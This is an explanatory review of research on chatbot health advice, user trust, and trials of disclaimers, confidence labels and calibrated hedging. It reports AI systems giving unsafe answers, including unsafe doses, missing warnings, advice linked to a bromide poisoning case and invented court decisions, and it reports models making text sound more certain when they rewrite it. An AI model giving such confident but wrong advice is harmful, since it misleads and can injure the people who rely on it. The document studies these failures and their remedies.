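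In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model's advice depends on who seems to be asking. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 mental-health cases, with each question written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many models answered clinicians in the style of a professional consultation and gave patients and relatives simpler, more hedged advice. A user's apparent expertise can therefore change how certain a model sounds, even when the model has no persona.

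Smaller studies report different rates of disclaimers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain but only 28% of answers about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy*, GPT-4o gave them in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays. Sharma and colleagues found rates of only 1% to 2% for some OpenAI models on chest X-rays and skin images by late 2024. The studies used different images and questions, and perhaps different model versions, so no single percentage describes how often chatbots give disclaimers.

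None of these audits measured how certain the answers sounded. An answer can include a disclaimer without hedging, as in "I'm not a doctor, but this is a tension headache." It can also hedge and refer the user to a doctor without a disclaimer, as in "This may be a tension headache, so see a doctor if it gets worse." The decline in disclaimers shows that models became less likely to say they aren't professionals, without being told to act as one. Users could more easily mistake an answer without a disclaimer for professional advice, but testing whether disclaimers change what users do requires trials.

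### How much people use chatbots for health advice

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were paid to share them. Health accounted for 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. About a third of the health conversations concerned symptoms or the care of a particular condition. The participants came from a crowdwork platform, so these aren't national figures, and the study has no figures on how often people ask about law or money.

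A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rated about one in five of the health conversations as high-risk. The faults included unsafe doses, missing warnings and failure to refer users to a professional. More than half the users in each country had received at least one high-risk answer. When the rating included what users had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations, about one in four of the conversations that had seemed safe were rated unsafe for the user involved. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an ulcer.

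No clinician made these ratings, which describe the risk in the answers, not harm to users. Together with the audits, the ratings suggest that people often receive questionable advice from ordinary chatbots with no medical title. How often people follow that advice is unknown outside the experiments on wrong advice.

### What patients say about trust

In *Trust and verification in AI-enabled physician chatbots for chronic disease management*, Alzghaibi (2026) surveyed 475 adults in Saudi Arabia who had diabetes or high blood pressure. The "AI physician chatbots" were ordinary assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Every participant answered questions about an "AI physician chatbot", so the survey can't show whether the word "physician" affected their trust.

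| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the medical information it provides | 44.6% |
| It helps me decide between self-care and professional care | 41.3% |
| I use it to verify health information I see online | 54.8% |
| I am comfortable relying on it alongside professional care | 66.9% |

People were more comfortable with using a chatbot alongside a doctor than with trusting it on its own. All 14 survey statements were favourable to the chatbot, so participants who tend to agree with any statement would have raised these figures. The participants came from patient groups on WhatsApp and Facebook, so they were probably more used to the internet than most patients.

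Alzghaibi reports that a majority clearly rejected chatbots as a replacement for professional diagnosis. That claim rests on 23 written comments, about 5% of the sample, and the paper doesn't state how many people answered the open questions. The ratings are better evidence of caution, because a quarter of participants disagreed that they trusted the chatbot's medical information.

A person can trust chatbots in general and still doubt a particular answer. The TAIGHA scale, by Kopka and colleagues, measures trust in one piece of health advice the person has just read. Five of its ten statements express trust and five express distrust. Each set covers both beliefs, such as "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks", and feelings, such as being tense or comfortable about following the advice. A shorter version has four statements.

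Kopka and colleagues tested the scale on 385 people in the United Kingdom. Its trust score correlated at 0.35 with switching to the AI's advice, compared with 0.24 for an older scale about automated systems in general. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the new scale may not predict switching any better. People's general tendency to trust technology hardly predicted switching (0.07).

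The scale leaves out institutional framing and perceived clinical authority, the impressions an expert label is supposed to create. Researchers could still use it to compare the same advice with and without the label "AI cardiologist", but they would need separate questions to measure whether the label made the adviser seem more expert.

### Two documented cases of reliance

Kopka and colleagues mention a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism, or bromide poisoning, after following ChatGPT's advice on how to reduce salt intake. Bromide is chemically related to the chloride in table salt.

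The case is much weaker evidence about expert personas or tone, because Kopka and colleagues don't quote the exchange or say whether the user had asked ChatGPT to answer as a doctor or dietitian. The wording matters because confidently recommending bromide as a food ingredient would be a different mistake from listing it as a chemical substitute for chloride, with a warning that the user ignored. A single case also can't show how often such harm occurs.

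Biswas and Lin describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York in 2023 sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions invented by an AI system. Unlike most patients, the lawyers had the training to look the decisions up, but expertise protects users only if they check. The case doesn't show whether the lawyers failed to check because of the AI's authoritative style.

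## Trials of disclaimers, uncertainty labels and better-matched wording

A developer can warn users that a model makes mistakes, mark answers in which the model has low confidence, or make the model's wording less certain when its confidence is lower. All of these may make people rely on the model less. This helps only if reliance on wrong answers falls more than reliance on right ones, because people who ignore a model altogether also lose its good advice. In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people given clickable sources followed fewer wrong answers and more right ones.

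### The claim that disclaimers create overconfidence

According to the subtitle of *The Transparency Trap*, AI disclaimers "create overconfidence in high-stakes decisions". The paper proposes that people trust a system more when it admits its limits because this makes it look honest. The study used 24 short texts about finance, medicine and AI-generated information. Each text had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in ordinary type at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. The 52 participants saw about ten texts each and gave 378 sets of ratings.

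One participant commented that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence. Some people may well react this way, but the only evidence is comments like this one. The study collected 99 ratings of texts without a disclaimer and 279 of texts with one, but the paper doesn't compare trust between the two.

The paper does compare how much people thought the disclaimer had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.23 for ordinary type, 3.40 for bold and 3.26 for the banner, and placement had no significant effect. Texts with no disclaimer scored 3.12. People therefore reported a moderate influence from something that wasn't there, which makes their other answers to this question hard to interpret. The paper also suggests that people have learned to overlook banners, because the banner on AI texts scored 3.11, 0.01 below no disclaimer.

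The study didn't vary whether the texts were correct, so it can't show whether disclaimers help people reject bad advice. The overconfidence claim is still a reasonable hypothesis, but the study didn't test it.

### A disclaimer on law-school logic questions

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports a trial with 400 American participants. They answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

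A quarter of the participants saw the advice unchanged. Another quarter saw it with a reminder at the end to verify the information, because the model might not know the full context. The rest saw either advice with uncertain words highlighted or advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the logic questions when it differed from their own.

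| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

The disclaimer led people to follow wrong advice 12 percentage points less often and right advice slightly more often. To summarise this, Bo and colleagues divide the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04), and no other change to the advice raised it significantly.

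The result did not hold for the jars. There, advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the participant's first guess, and one measure counted people as relying on advice if they moved more than halfway towards it. By that measure, the disclaimer lowered reliance on good advice from 80% to 74% and on bad advice from 61% to 53%. The two falls were similar in size, and the ratio hardly changed.

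The success on the logic questions may also be luck. Bo and colleagues ran twelve tests of the ratio, testing each of three changes to the advice once on the logic questions and at three thresholds on the jars. One result at p = .04 among twelve would not be surprising even if none of the changes worked. There were only two logic questions, and the disclaimer may have suited one of them. People's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

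Still, a disclaimer is easy to add and took participants little extra time. It also seems to have affected how sure people were of their mistakes. Among participants who saw the disclaimer and followed the advice, confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may wear off as people learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer.

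Leaving the answer unstated demanded more of participants, who had to work out what the model was recommending. On the logic questions, this lowered reliance on wrong advice more than on right advice. On the jar task, people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, and many didn't. Reliance on good advice fell from 80% to 45% and on bad advice from 61% to 45%, so people no longer relied more on good advice than on bad.

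### Longer warnings about health advice

If people overlook a one-line disclaimer, a fuller explanation might work better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 500 American adults. A control group of 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a chat window. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Everyone then viewed the same five conversations with unedited ChatGPT answers, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

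The cards lowered average trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Trust fell on all four subscales, which covered beliefs about the models' competence and honesty, and willingness to depend on them, to share personal information, and to follow their advice. Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about language models in general. Extra cards about how the models work made no significant difference (p = .071).

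Zhou and colleagues had predicted that the cards would also make people more confident in deciding when to use a model, but confidence did not differ significantly with the cards (3.85) and without them (3.97, p = .227). This isn't necessarily a failure, because confidence was already high and people who overestimate their own judgement ought to become less confident. The written comments are more discouraging. Many people resolved to be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

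Nobody classified the five ChatGPT answers as right or wrong, and participants didn't have to act on them, so the experiment can't show whether the cards made people more selective or just more suspicious. Lower trust may not mean much less reliance, since the two were only modestly correlated in the health study by Kopka and colleagues. Participants who read the cards had also just rated how important each risk was, so some of the fall in trust may come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

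The effect of the cards depended on what people already knew. In the control group, participants who scored lowest on two questions about language models trusted the models most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought low scorers' trust closer to that of better-informed participants, but only the better-informed became more confident in their decisions. These exploratory results come from a very short test, but they suggest that people who understand why a model makes mistakes can use a warning more easily.

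People who had read the cards were also less inclined than the control group to choose a model over a web search for medical questions or for help with an impairment. Both groups preferred the model for emotional companionship.

### Highlighted words and confidence labels

Highlighting individual words can show readers which parts of an answer to doubt, which a disclaimer under every answer can't do. Bo and colleagues coloured a word pink if GPT-4o had given it a probability below about 61%, and red if below about 37%. On the logic questions, reliance on wrong advice fell by 18 percentage points and reliance on right advice fell by 14, although the 14-point fall was not statistically significant.

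This technically meets the standard, but like the random hedges Kim and colleagues tested, it could do harm when the model is usually right. If the model were right in 90 of 100 disagreements with its user, the same percentages would mean that users rejected about 13 more right answers and only 2 more wrong ones.

Highlighting also marks uncertainty about word choice, which doesn't reliably show whether a claim is true. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" when either word would state the same fact, or assign high probability to every word in a false sentence. Participants who saw the advice with highlighting rated it as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw it unchanged.

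In another large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on small pieces of text instead increased agreement with the AI, without making people better at detecting errors. Perhaps the unmarked text looked more reliable by comparison. When the marks were on the relations between pieces of information, people clicked on fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have used the marks in place of checking, which is a problem if the marks are wrong.

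A simpler option is to label the whole answer. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer about a physics problem, the dose of a blood-pressure drug or how to care for a snake plant. The answer came with a label reading high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage, source icons, source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or none of these.

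Plain confidence labels drew the highest initial trust, followed by source icons, and both drew significantly more trust than percentages. No other differences in trust were significant, including those between each indicator and no indicator. Half the answers were wrong, so the highest trust was not the best result.

People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the right answers 3.776 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.628, even though the wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Among people who saw some signal of confidence, answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. The signal changed ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and its effect was similar for right and wrong answers.

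Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so one would expect this result. In a product, high confidence should go to right answers more often, and the same small effect would then help people. How much it helped would depend on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The experiment measured only ratings, so the effect on what people do is unknown.

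After giving these ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Overall, it fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence signal than among those shown a low-confidence one (0.57 points against 0.41). This gives some support to the idea that a confident mistake reduces trust in an adviser more, although trust in the high-confidence group also started higher and so had more room to fall.

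People also interpret confidence figures differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users before the experiment. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so checking it again was unnecessary. For someone who reads it that way, "85% confident" would discourage checking even when the figure is perfectly calibrated.

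### Asking the model to reflect on its confidence

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, try to get the uncertainty into the model's own sentences. They split an answer into its separate claims. A language model scores how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1, and they compare this score with the model's internal confidence in the claim:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n - \text{confidence}_n\bigr|$$

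Here $N$ is the number of claims, and $F$ is 1 when the wording matches the model's confidence in every claim. For example, the answer "Ibuprofen raises blood pressure, and paracetamol is probably safer" makes two claims. If they score 1.0 and 0.7 for decisiveness, and the model's confidence in them is 0.8 and 0.7 respectively, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so $F$ is 0.9.

MetaFaith produces hedged answers through prompting rather than by rewriting finished answers. One language model receives a "master prompt" and writes instructions for a second model to reflect on how sure it is and express this in its answer. The developer places these instructions in the second model's system prompt. This requires no further training and no access to the model's internal workings.

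Liu and colleagues tested the method on 19 models and 10 sets of questions. Faithfulness, their term for the match between wording and internal confidence, improved by up to 61%. Simply telling a model to express uncertainty brought only small gains. In a comparison by human judges, answers written with *MetaFaith* won 83% of the time against answers written with such a simple instruction. (The abstract describes the losing answers as the models' original ones, which would be an easier comparison.)

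The judges' choices show which answers they preferred, not whether they could spot mistakes. A high $F$ also doesn't mean that an answer is right, because a model that is certain of something false and states it without hedging gets a perfect score.

### Rewriting an answer to match its chance of being right

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) rewrite finished answers and use the truth to decide how confident the wording should be. In their most successful version, the model answers the same question 20 times, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group serves as the confidence, so if that group has 14 of the 20 answers, the confidence is 70%.

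This figure may be too high, so the next step corrects it. The researchers take some questions with known answers and fit a curve that relates the model's confidence to how often it was right:

$$\mu' = \sigma\bigl(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\bigr)$$

Here $\mu$ is the original confidence and $\mu'$ the corrected one. The logit of $\mu$ is the logarithm of $\mu/(1-\mu)$, and $\sigma$ turns the result back into a probability. Both $w$ and $b$ come from the questions with known answers. For example, if $w$ were 1 and $b$ were −1, a confidence of 70% would become 46%.

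The method then needs wording that sounds about 46% sure. Three small language models have rated a list of hedging expressions for how confident each makes a statement sound. The method selects the 30 expressions with average ratings closest to 46%, then keeps the five whose spread of ratings fits best. An editing model rewrites the answer with the help of these five. "The capital is Canberra" might become "The capital could be Canberra, though I'm not certain."

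Across five open models, the rewriting reduced calibration error by an average of 50% on MMLU, 59% on a set of reading questions and 45% on questions about common misconceptions. Yeh and colleagues also measured how much a reader would have to revise their belief on learning whether the answer was right, with a heavier penalty for wording that readers would all interpret in the same misleading way. This measure fell by 22% on MMLU and by 66% on the other two sets. They also call it faithfulness, but it compares the wording with the truth, whereas MetaFaith's measure compares the wording with the model's own confidence.

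This research used language models instead of human readers. The same three models rated the hedging expressions and judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, which gave the method an advantage. Yeh and colleagues checked these models against human ratings of similar wording, but they did not test whether people relied less on wrong answers after the rewriting.

The editing step can itself change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that when language models rewrite a text, most are 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make it more certain as to make it less certain. Instructions reduced these changes but did not eliminate them. An editor that receives specific hedges to insert may do better. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a later method that trains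 a model and then has an editor add the hedges. It reports similar results with editing models from Google and OpenAI.

### When a model doesn't know that it is wrong

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a model's confidence is often a poor sign of whether its answer is wrong. Hedging the least confident answers therefore did little to help readers find the errors.

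For example, suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges the 30 to which it assigns the lowest confidence. If 8 of those 30 are wrong, a reader who doubts every hedged answer and accepts the rest will doubt 22 right answers and accept 12 wrong ones. The reader may even trust those 12 more than if the model had never hedged, because the missing hedge looks like a sign of confidence.

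Yeh and colleagues' correction can't solve this problem. As long as $w$ is positive, the curve lowers or raises confidence without changing which answers rank as more confident. If a model gives the same wrong answer to one question 19 times out of 20 and the right answer to another only 12 times out of 20, the wrong answer will still sound surer after the rewriting.

Other ways of improving calibration have similar limits. Answer-Free Confidence Estimation gives one estimate for a whole set of questions, so it can't show which of ten answers is wrong. Moving an answer into the user's message corrects only a general bias towards the model's own answers.

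However, a model's confidence does partly track whether its answer is right. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the questions they selected had more clear differences in model confidence than usual, and Kim and Kang found that models' confidence was only slightly higher for right answers than for plausible wrong ones. Matched wording can therefore help, but probably less than its gains in calibration suggest. It would help least with confident mistakes, which users are also most likely to follow.

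### Remedies for answers written under an expert persona

The trials by Bo, Warren and Zhou and their colleagues did not test answers produced under an expert persona, so they don't show whether disclaimers, labels or longer warnings would work on such answers. Other studies may have tested this. The closest thing to an expert style was in Warren and colleagues' experiment, where one version of the gardening answer began with "Plant experts agree". The paper doesn't report responses to that version separately.

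These methods may work differently when the model has a persona. MetaFaith's instructions would have to be in the same system prompt as the persona, and Ji and colleagues found that assigning a role made models worse at following other instructions. A company's prompt could also tell the "senior physician" to be direct, which contradicts an instruction to express doubt. Rewriting the finished answer avoids that conflict, but the correction curve might need refitting if the persona changes how often the model is right or how often its answers agree.

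An expert persona might change how people interpret a disclaimer. "I may not have complete information about your context" sounds natural from a general assistant, but people might take it as a doctor's professional modesty if it comes from an "AI cardiologist". To test this, researchers could have a model answer medical questions with and without the persona, add the disclaimer to half of each set, and record how often people switch to right answers and how often they switch to wrong ones.
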